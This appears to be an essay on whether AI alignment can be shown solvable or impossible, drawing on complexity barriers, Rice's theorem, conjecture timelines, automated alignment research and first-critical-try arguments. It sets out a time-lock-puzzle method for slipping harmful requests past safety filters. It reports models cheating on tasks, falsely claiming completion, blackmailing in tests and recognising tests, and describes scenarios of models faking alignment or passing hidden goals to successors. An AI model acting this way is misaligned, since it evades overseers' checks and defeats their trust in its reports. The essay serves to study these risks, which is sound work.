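Two groups using unrelated techniques thus arrived at the same number from opposite sides. If P were equal to NP, there would be no border, and we would have to explain why so many results stop exactly where the border seems to be.

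This is still not proof. By the early 1970s, thirty years of work had produced no method that was fast in every case for linear programming, the planning problem that the simplex method solves. Somebody might have concluded that no such method existed, but Leonid Khachiyan found one in 1979. However, nobody had shown that linear programming was NP-complete, so a fast method for it didn't imply fast methods for thousands of other problems.

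In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP that people had believed for similar reasons. The new method isn't fast enough to settle P versus NP, which was still open in late November 2026. But the refutation bears out a warning in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* that the field's intuitions "have sometimes been wrong before".

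### Barriers that rule out methods of proof

People trying to prove that P ≠ NP have shown that several families of arguments will never work.

The earliest of these barriers, relativization, dates from 1975. It concerns imaginary computers with a helper that instantly answers one type of question. Most proofs about computation at the time would also have held for these computers, whatever type of question the helper answered. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one helper with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. A proof that holds with any helper would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them, so no proof of that type can settle whether P equals NP.

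In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, called natural proofs. To show that small circuits can't perform some task, researchers usually looked for a feature of that task that is absent from every task small circuits can perform. In nearly all the proofs that had worked, the feature was common among random tasks and easy to test for. But such a test could also distinguish the output of a cryptographic random-number generator from true randomness, which would break the generator. So if secure generators exist, no proof of this type can show that P ≠ NP.

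By that time some mathematicians had got past the 1975 barrier by translating logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique wasn't enough either, and called the new obstacle algebrization.

These barriers do not rule out a proof of P ≠ NP. Researchers can use them to reject a proposed proof quickly, by asking how it avoids each one, and to see what a better attempt has to do differently. Aaronson (2017), a survey of the problem, discusses a newer approach by Ryan Williams, who proved a limit on what certain circuits can do by first finding a slightly faster algorithm. His proof avoids all three barriers, though it is a long way from settling P versus NP.

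Soares claims that most alignment plans miss the same hard part. This would be a barrier of this type if somebody proved it, but at present it is one researcher's judgement about how training works. The 1975 proof was convincing because its definition was exact enough for anyone to check whether an argument fell under it.

### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation because the rotation keeps every point of the axis on the axis. If complex numbers are allowed, every linear transformation of a space with two or more, but finitely many, dimensions has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero point. The invariant subspace problem asks whether this is still true in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but keeps the ordinary notions of length and angle.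 To rule out trivial answers, the subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts the problem's history. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for compact operators, which behave much like transformations of a finite-dimensional space. Victor Lomonosov extended this to a larger class in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a more general setting where angles may not be defined, but the question stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

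Several people thought they had proved that the answer was yes. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in January 2013. A few days later someone found a gap, and Cowen and Gallardo withdrew the proof. In 2023 Enflo posted another proof, which other mathematicians never accepted.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, proving that the answer is no. It constructs an operator with no such subspace as the limit of simpler operators on larger and larger finite spaces. An internal research model had found the argument on 14 November, nine days after reading a construction from OpenAI's work on a less demanding version of the question.

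A computer checked every step of the proof, though Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out small differences between the paper and the version the computer checked. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) dealt with the main worry a few days later. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the already settled Banach case. Enflo's 2023 proof of the opposite result must therefore be wrong.

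For decades, mathematicians searched unsuccessfully both for a proof that every operator has an invariant subspace and for an operator that doesn't have one. The proof was impossible because a counterexample existed, though it was very hard to find. The failures did not show which search was hopeless. If anything, the record wrongly suggested that a proof was possible, because the partial results for Hilbert spaces were all cases where an invariant subspace exists. Alignment researchers whose methods work on present systems are in a similar position, since a method can work on every case they can test and still fail in general.

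The new theorem is only that at least one operator has no invariant subspace. Every compact operator still has one, and so do most of the operators that physicists use. The best-known impossibility results about AI have the same form and are just as easy to overgeneralize.

### Can a program check whether an AI is safe?

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, is the usual starting point. It says that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has some particular property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. The proof is short enough to give for the property of never doing harm:

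1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. It reads the code of any program and always reports correctly whether the program will ever do harm.
2. Take any harmless program A. Write a new program that runs A and then, if A ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if A finishes. By asking the checker about the new program, you can find out whether A will finish or run for ever.
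4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can find this out for every A. So the perfect checker doesn't exist.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this type to conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Their result assumes an AI that could run any program. It also requires a checker that covers every case, never makes a mistake and always finishes.

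The theorem no longer applies if any one of these demands is relaxed. A checker may answer "not sure", and the operator can then refuse to run the program. Ordinary programming tools already work this way, rejecting some harmless programs to be certain about the ones they accept. Developers can also write a system so that it is easy to check. Engineers did this with seL4, the core of an operating system, and proved in 2009 that its code meets its specification. Similarly, Gabriel Melo and colleagues used Rice's theorem in 2025 to show that no method can decide for every AI whether it is aligned, and argued for building AI out of operations already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that it always stops.

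The theorem allows checkable systems, but nobody has yet used one of these ways around it to align a capable AI. The seL4 engineers had a precise specification, whereas nobody can write down in code what people intend. Today's models also come out of training as billions of numbers, rather than being built from parts proved safe.

It also permits guarantees that hold only with high probability. If a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. That confidence depends on future tasks resembling the tested ones and on the system behaving the same way outside tests. The work on covert behaviour showed that some models behave differently when they are being tested.

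Yampolskiy replies that small risks add up. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 uses is 63%. That is correct if the risk per use stays the same. But if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% no matter how many years passed. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can keep reducing the risk fast enough to keep the total low, and undecidability has no bearing on that.

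In 2021 Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic surveyed the impossibility results that might apply to AI and sorted them by how they work. Some derive a contradiction, as Turing did. Others show that nobody can tell two cases apart, use mathematical induction, prove that two desirable properties exclude each other, or show that a calculation would take too long. Each theorem has its own assumptions, and Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems were too specific, or had hidden assumptions that limited their use. They concluded that results of the contradiction type rule out a 100% guarantee of security. This is a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's statement that the control problem is unsolvable.

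### A proof about filters

Some companies protect their models with filters, which are separate programs that screen the requests going into a model or the answers coming out. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can work.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The puzzle is to calculate

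r<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod n

which means squaring *r* again and again, *t* times in all, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who knows only these numbers has to do ten squarings one after another, and ends with 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can use this to replace the exponent 2<sup>10</sup> with 4. Since 2<sup>4</sup> is also 16, two squarings are enough. With large primes and a *t* in the billions, the slow route takes a long time even on many computers, while the shortcut still takes a moment.

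An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, with the answer to the puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices between words. The attacker uses the digits to make those choices, so the prompt reads like any other innocent prompt.
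3. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings while the model is in use. They also need a model built to carry out the last step. Two further versions of the result allow the filter much more time, but one requires the model to share a secret key with the attacker, and the other requires it to publish a key for the attacker to use.

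For filters on answers, Ball and colleagues proved that any model has a variant, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from the original model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In this theorem, an answer is harmful if an imaginary judge who can solve the hidden puzzle calls it harmful. They have a realistic worry in mind, though this definition sounds artificial. An AI might write a complicated plan for cutting a company's costs that quietly recommends dropping certain types of client, and a reviewer might not notice.

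These theorems rule out a general guarantee that an outside filter that uses little compute will make any model safe, no matter who built the model. They leave open how well filters work against the attacks people actually use, since ordinary models aren't built to decode hidden puzzles. They don't cover methods that read or change a model's internal workings, and they aren't evidence against training the model itself to behave well, the direction Ball and colleagues recommend.

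Critics can object that this proof, like the 2001 proof about obfuscation, depends on specially constructed programs. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical.

Ball and colleagues also apply their result to Scientist AI, a proposed system that would predict without pursuing goals. Its designers suggest using it to screen the actions of a more dangerous AI. If Scientist AI is weaker than that AI, the theorems about prompts imply it can miss harmful requests. If it is just as capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would run the dangerous AI at all. One possible reason is that a system that only predicts may be unable to do the work people want an agent for.

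The puzzle is secure only if nobody can quickly find the prime factors of *n*, another assumption that rests on failed attacks. If the rumours about 2048-bit RSA are true, a filter might be able to use the attacker's shortcut on keys of that size. Lattice-based puzzles would be an alternative. So even a theorem about what AI safety methods can't do may depend indirectly on a record of failed attacks.

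### Should more people look for a proof?

Yampolskiy complained in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control advanced AI in principle. He thinks researchers should settle this before spending heavily on solutions, and says computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before working on it. By 2023 one large foundation had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists. Others who share Yampolskiy's suspicion that control may be impossible have suggested that funders spend a few million on research that assumes there is none. These researchers would define "control", "general AI" and "safe" precisely, state the rules that any such system must obey, and see whether a contradiction follows.

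Researchers could hedge with little effort by also looking for an impossibility proof. A proof that covered the practical goal would prevent a great deal of wasted work and give governments a strong reason to prohibit the systems in question. Working on both sides of a question also has a respectable precedent. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* repeats advice, which its editor recalls as probably coming from the computer scientist John Hopcroft, that anyone who spends the week trying to prove P ≠ NP should spend Friday afternoon trying to prove P = NP.

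The main reply is that the existing proofs don't cover the practical goal, which is to make one particular system safe enough. Developers can choose how to build that system, and they don't need a checker that works on every possible program or a filter that can protect any model from any attacker. None of the theorems described here shows that this goal is impossible.

The proposal also faces a difficulty that the circle squarers didn't have, because there is no agreed mathematical definition of "pursues what its developers intend". Everyone agreed on what it meant to draw with a ruler and compass, and Wantzel could translate those rules into algebra. If the definition is too strict, the proof will rule out only a perfection that nobody needs, and if it is too loose, a system could meet it and still be dangerous. A proof that some design is safe would also need a definition, so work on one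 would help both sides.

The money is probably better spent on smaller results than on one grand proof. One such result would be a theorem that, under conditions real models meet, no method relying only on human ratings can tell an honest model from one that imitates what people believe. This would do for alignment what the 1975 barrier did for P versus NP. Researchers could stop working on one large family of proposals and would know what the next proposal had to add. ARC's argument about the two reporters comes close, but nobody has shown that real models meet its conditions.

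## Do past failures predict how the next attempts will go?

Until somebody proves such a theorem, people have to judge new alignment proposals partly by how earlier ones turned out. That works only if the new proposals share whatever caused the earlier results. If four restaurants have gone bankrupt at the same address because hardly anyone walks down the street, a fifth will probably go bankrupt too. But if the first four failed because they served bad food, the fifth may do well.

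Future attempts at alignment could differ from past ones in two ways. Researchers may become much more productive now that AI does part of their work, in which case the record makes the future look too bleak. The systems may also become so much harder to align that even past successes are a poor guide to future attempts.

### Which past cases count?

Every case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and probability theory doesn't determine which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, an insurer might want to estimate how long a fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live. The death rates for fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners are different, so the estimate depends on which rate the insurer uses.

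The track record of a proposal to train models on human ratings in some new way also depends on which past cases we compare it to. On the strict count, every alignment proposal so far has failed. But training on human ratings has been very successful at making chatbots helpful. And if the question is whether such training can align a system whose work the raters can't follow, there are no past cases.

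The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended predicting from the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. That was possible in the post-quantum cryptography competition, where it made sense to separate the lattice designs from the rest. Alignment has too few cases to divide up like this, and nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence.

A wider class, such as hard problems in general, has plenty of cases, but people remember the successes better than the failures. Suppose people solve 30 out of 100 hard problems, and 80% of the solved problems become famous but only 20% of the unsolved ones do. Then 24 of the 38 famous problems are solved, so someone who counts only famous problems would estimate a success rate of 63% instead of 30%.

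Someone who cites smallpox eradication and program obfuscation to comfort a discouraged alignment researcher is choosing examples that succeeded after earlier attempts failed. Far fewer people have heard of the campaign against hookworm, which failed to eradicate the disease. A pessimist can make the opposite selection by citing perpetual motion and squaring the circle, which are both impossible.

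### How long conjectures stay open

One way to avoid hand-picking cases is to start from a list somebody else made. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts collected the mathematical conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014. The group recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled, and updated the list in 2020. Its method also uses the conjectures that are still open. For each age, it compares the number of conjectures still open when they reached that age with the number settled at that age.

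The share of conjectures still open halved about every 117 years. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any one year and a 6% chance in any ten, and 86% of conjectures would still be open after 25 years. If alignment is like these conjectures, it isn't surprising that it is still unsolved after 25 years, and a solution in the next decade is unlikely.

The rate at which mathematicians settle open conjectures appears to be roughly constant. A conjecture that has been open for two hundred years has the same 6% chance of being settled in the next decade as one proposed last year, so in this class a long history of failure has no bearing on what happens next. This is surprising, because if the list were a mixture of easy and nearly hopeless problems, the easy ones would be solved first and the rate would drop with age. Perhaps new mathematical tools arrive fast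 enough to make up for that.

Biases in the list may also hide a drop. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old problems look more solvable than they are. Very hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the typical wait look too long. Few of the conjectures are old enough to show what happens at the far end of the curve. The list is better than a handful of favourite examples, but it contains only problems that somebody thought worth writing about.

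Bergal adds that the figures are relevant to AI only to the extent that AI's open theoretical problems resemble mathematical ones. Alignment, unlike a mathematical conjecture, has no precise statement that would let everyone agree on whether a proof settles it.

### Five features to compare

A forecaster can compare alignment with other problems feature by feature, instead of looking for one class that fits it. Five features strongly affect how quickly people find their mistakes and whether they can then try again.

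| Problem | Repeated tries | Quick feedback | Opponent that adapts | Deadline | Agreed test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Yes | Fairly, since attacks took months or years | Yes, other cryptographers | No | Yes, a definition and a proof |
| Smallpox | Yes, country by country | Yes, weekly reports | No | Only a target date | Yes, no more cases |
| Squaring the circle | Yes | Yes, for a good geometer | No | No | Yes, an exact construction |
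| Aligning present systems | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since models can recognise tests | Only release dates | Partly, benchmarks for known failures |
| Aligning systems beyond human checking | Not after a fatal mistake | No | Possibly the system itself | Yes, if rivals keep building | No |

These features affect how fast people learn, but not whether a solution exists. People tried to square the circle for two thousand years, with a clear goal and no opponent, and the task was still impossible. The good conditions did eventually lead to an answer, when Lindemann proved that it couldn't be done.

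Fixing present AI systems is a lot like fighting smallpox, because developers can try a method, measure the result within days and try again. A failed method therefore usually helps them find a better one, and the histories of smallpox and obfuscation are fair grounds for hope about fixing today's models.

These precedents offer much less hope about systems whose work people can't check. Even the precedents in which opponents adapted differ from alignment. The cryptographers who broke obfuscation candidates published their attacks, and designers learned from them, but a model that found a way around its training would have a reason to hide it.

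Some entries in the last row are disputed. A slowdown that all the leading companies agreed to would remove the deadline, and a well-aligned system wouldn't be an opponent. But no past case combines all five unfavourable answers, so we can't assume that alignment research will succeed or fail as often as ordinary research has.

### What AI has done for mathematics

In January 2026, someone using the AI Impacts figures would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being settled that year. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

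On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Claude had helped find. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day.

Other results had come quickly that year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in First Proof, a challenge that allowed one week. On a Sunday afternoon in July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Fortune (2026) reported that the result had passed its checks by the time one London mathematician woke the next morning. The exponential time hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem followed in the autumn.

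The conjectures had not become easier since 2020, but AI systems were now working on them too. The old half-life describes how long a conjecture stays open when only people are working on it, so it is a poor guide to the next ten years even if AI Impacts measured it accurately.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

If AI can do the same for alignment, twenty-five years of slow human progress may say little about the next five. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten faults that researchers can already measure:

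- sycophancy
- obeying jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one went round the same loop:

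1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results the other copies had posted.
2. It chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result.

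The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

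For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

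Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest between people and agents was uneven. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. A more informative comparison is between 30 runs that the team started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

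Attempts that take few resources weaken the pessimist's premise that few attempts remain. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 150 independent attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one. But the agents' attempts weren't independent. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents that all read the same literature may produce many proposals based on the same few ideas.

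Companies hope to have each model help align its successor, and Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to that. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

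### Research without a reliable checker

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research can't be checked automatically. By contrast, a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a benchmark could score a cure for sycophancy. The paper is by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, including Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate.

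Somebody eventually has to estimate how likely a new model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internal activity, because they can't give the model a chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They then have to judge what those signs mean for a far more capable system, and that judgement may be wrong even if every experiment is sound.

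They also have to combine overlapping evidence. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten tests each detect half of all schemers and never flag an honest model. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption and detect no schemers, a model that passes all ten still has about a 9% chance of being one.

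Other sciences cope with bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. With a very capable AI, releasing the model might be the experiment that exposes the mistake.

They expect these errors to be harder to find when AI agents do the research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent saves a test for scheming under a file name that lets the model taking it recognize it as a test.

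Current models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and most of that cheating was resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. But that experiment had fixed benchmarks and hidden test data, which the harder research lacks. Models were also poor judges of safety proposals in TASTE.

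So research without a checker will probably speed up much less than research with one. If AI does 70% of alignment research a hundred times faster, and the other 30% is judgement that takes people as long as before, a project that used to take 100 days would take about 31. That is only about three times faster. If 95% of the work on making models more capable can be automated in the same way, that work becomes about 17 times faster. Alignment research would then fall further behind, even though it was moving faster than before. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry, since some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and those take far longer to study than a 30-minute training run.

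The record could also become misleading. Past proposals mostly failed in public, when a critic found the flaw. If AI agents produce convincing research with flaws nobody can find, the list of failures will stop growing even if the methods are unsound.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's argument that the future will be worse than the record starts from a limit on testing. In his essay for MIRI, he accepts that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from systems too weak to kill anyone, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everybody. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the phrase in its title to the first point, if there ever is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

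In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after" (quoted in Adler, *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Before the gap, developers can test a system and correct it. After it, the system would win a fight against them, so every safety method must already work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this problem with three kinds of engineering.

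The first comparison is with space probes, which nobody can reach after launch. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds the example of Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think fuel vapour leaked past a valve during the flight and caused an explosion. Engineers knew the physics and had tested the parts, but no ground test reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

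Engineers designed an earlier mission, the Viking 1 lander, to accept software updates by radio so that they could correct later mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. An off switch for an AI, or a plan to retrain it later, could fail in the same way if a fault affects the switch or the retraining process.

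Nuclear reactors have narrow margins. If each splitting atom causes on average 1.01 others to split, the reaction is about 21,000 times stronger after 1,000 rounds, but at 0.99 it dies away. Adler points out that nuclear engineers know exactly where this threshold is, while nobody knows at what point an AI becomes extremely dangerous. The reactor design used at Chernobyl had a good record from many years of ordinary operation. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test that took it outside those ordinary conditions.

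A program can work for every ordinary user and still fail when an attacker finds an unusual input that its designers overlooked. A very capable AI could search for gaps in its own restrictions as persistently as an attacker would.

### What critics say about the comparisons

Critics of the probe analogy can point out that a probe flies once, whereas companies release a somewhat more capable model every few months, and millions of people use each one. If models were becoming inclined to act against their developers, some would probably try clumsily long before any could succeed. People might ignore these warnings, but they would have had many chances to act on them.

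Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They do so by practising in similar enough conditions where mistakes do less harm. The important question is how similar those conditions are to the real attempt.

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers whose teams searched for a model's hidden objective, makes the most careful version of this reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but he thinks the chance of disaster at each level of capability depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker systems, such as doing safety research, improving defences and getting those systems to help. He therefore thinks a forecast that leaves out this preparation will be much worse. He says Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to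 expect it to help.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with the analogy of an artist who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. Yudkowsky argues that developers won't learn enough from weaker systems, not that they will learn nothing.

Both sides are therefore arguing about a quantity nobody has measured. Suppose a safety method has worked in 1,000 tests on weaker systems. Laplace's rule gives it a 99.9% chance of working in the next test of the same kind. But if there is a 30% chance that the method stops working once a system could overpower people, its chance of working on that system is at most 70%. Only evidence about the change in conditions can raise that limit, so another million tests on weak systems wouldn't help.

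Yudkowsky and Soares treat that risk as close to certain. Their three analogies show that careful engineers can fail when conditions change, but plenty of probes have reached their targets and most reactors have never exploded. The analogies are a good reason not to assume that a method will carry over, but we can't use them to estimate how often one will fail to.

Adler finds the book persuasive overall but is torn about whether developers would get only one chance. It seems to him that they should be able to build in a second, for instance by detecting a misaligned system early and switching it off. But the detection would have to work the first time, and he wouldn't want to bet on that with so much at stake.

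### Has anyone met the hard version?

Hubinger is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he also doubts that we can learn much about later systems from present results. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he describes three ways training might produce a misaligned model and gives the odds of catastrophe he assigned to each in early 2024.

He thought there was a 5% to 10% chance that just training a large enough model to predict text would create a dangerous agent. Models have become much larger since then without this happening, and he has lowered his estimate to between 1% and 5%. Experience can therefore change a forecast when it bears directly on the danger being forecast.

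The next possibility, at 10% to 15%, was that later training would bring out a misaligned character from the many a model can imitate. This has happened, but only in what he calls the easy version, with faults that anyone could spot. He compares some of these characters to villains in stories about AI. More capable models may imitate a cleverer misaligned AI that hides its aims.

He was most worried by long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, and put the chance of catastrophe at 20% to 25%. He sets out the danger in four steps:

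1. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on such tasks, which reward gathering money and influence.
2. Enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents like that would pretend to be aligned, so that developers don't change their goals.
4. Once an agent is pretending, training that looks only at results has no reason to correct it.

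By November 2025, Hubinger thought, companies had hardly begun this kind of training, so nobody had seen whether existing methods could deal with it.

If he is right, successes on present models predict little about the hard version. Anthropic's researchers could get rid of blackmail in tests because they could see it, but the hard version consists of faults that developers can't see. Yudkowsky reaches a similar view by another route. He guesses that deliberate deception of programmers will appear about midway through the problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would first appear after it.

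Hubinger's argument also weakens the case for pessimism. A method may have failed on an early model because the model was too weak to use it. Debate, for example, needs capable debaters. Pessimists also can't consistently treat a chatbot's blackmail as proof that the hard problem is unsolvable while dismissing the fix as a solution to the easy problem.

His essay is now a year old, which is a long time in this field. If the insiders who spoke to Axios are right about models that hide their reasoning, companies may be starting to face the hard version of the problem, and results from 2025 are already a weaker guide to how the next attempts will go than they were.

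### Failing often enough to learn

The commenter who compared alignment to bridge-building thinks developers can fail many times and survive. He expects AI to improve smoothly, so no single new model will suddenly be able to take over the world. Each aligned model can then help check the next one, which will be only slightly more capable.

Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and thinks it may well work. But he answered that a misaligned model doesn't need to be able to take over the world itself. If developers use it to design its successor, it could pass on its own goals instead of the developers' and leave the takeover to a later model. That failure would look like a success at the time.

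People can therefore learn from a failure only if they notice it, and one way to make sure they do is to cause it on purpose. Hubinger wants researchers to build models with a known fault and test whether a method can find and remove it. For the long-task danger, they could train a small model to run a simulated business and check whether it starts hiding its aims. Yudkowsky accepts that such experiments can help if researchers foresee all the dangerous problems, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the real system, but he doubts they will do all three.

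Researchers can partly test the last of those conditions. Chen and colleagues did so by checking whether their methods' success carried over to larger models. Before training each new model, companies could publish a list of the safety methods they expect to keep working without changes. A long run of correct predictions would be much better evidence about the next model than any count of old proposals. But it wouldn't show whether the methods will keep working on the first system that people can't overpower, because nobody can test that in advance.

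## Who has to prove what before a powerful system is built?

Because nobody can run that test in advance, people will have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to build such a system. Each side tends to say the other bears the burden of proof. A burden of proof is a rule about which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so the defendant goes free if the jury is unsure.

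### Belief and action

Suppose your brother comes to clean your gutters, and only your ladder is long enough. If he has no good evidence that the ladder is safe, he shouldn't climb it. But he can reasonably have no opinion about whether it is safe, and doesn't have to believe it is unsafe.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) explain in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* why one side sometimes needs more evidence than the other. In their example, your brother would like clean gutters but cares much more about his life, so he needs good evidence that it's safe before he climbs up, and none to stay on the ground. If he were late for an appointment and came to a fork in the road, the burden would be even, because either wrong turn would be equally bad, and he should just follow the better evidence. The burden is also even when people only want to know the truth, because whatever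 makes a claim more likely makes its denial less likely by the same amount.

Having evidence is also different from having to show it. Aijaz and colleagues compare this to a visa, which a foreign visitor may need to have but not to carry everywhere. An AI company could have good private evidence that its model is safe and still have to show it to a regulator.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford think people have been too quick to apply the legal idea of a burden of proof to ordinary argument. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. People who only want to know whether alignment is possible can put the chance at 30% or 60% without declaring a winner. Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno reply in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) that the two settings are more alike than Hahn and Oaksford allow. They borrow a case from the legal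 scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which one man urges an investor to put money into his property and another man argues against it. If the investor stays in doubt, he keeps his money, so the opponent wins even if he says nothing. But the investor, like a court, has to make a decision, so the example fits Hahn and Oaksford's view quite well.

The claims "alignment will fail" and "nobody should build this system yet" need different amounts of evidence. A person can be undecided about the first and still accept the second, just as the members of the Paris Academy could refuse to read essays on squaring the circle without claiming it was impossible.

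### Arguments from ignorance

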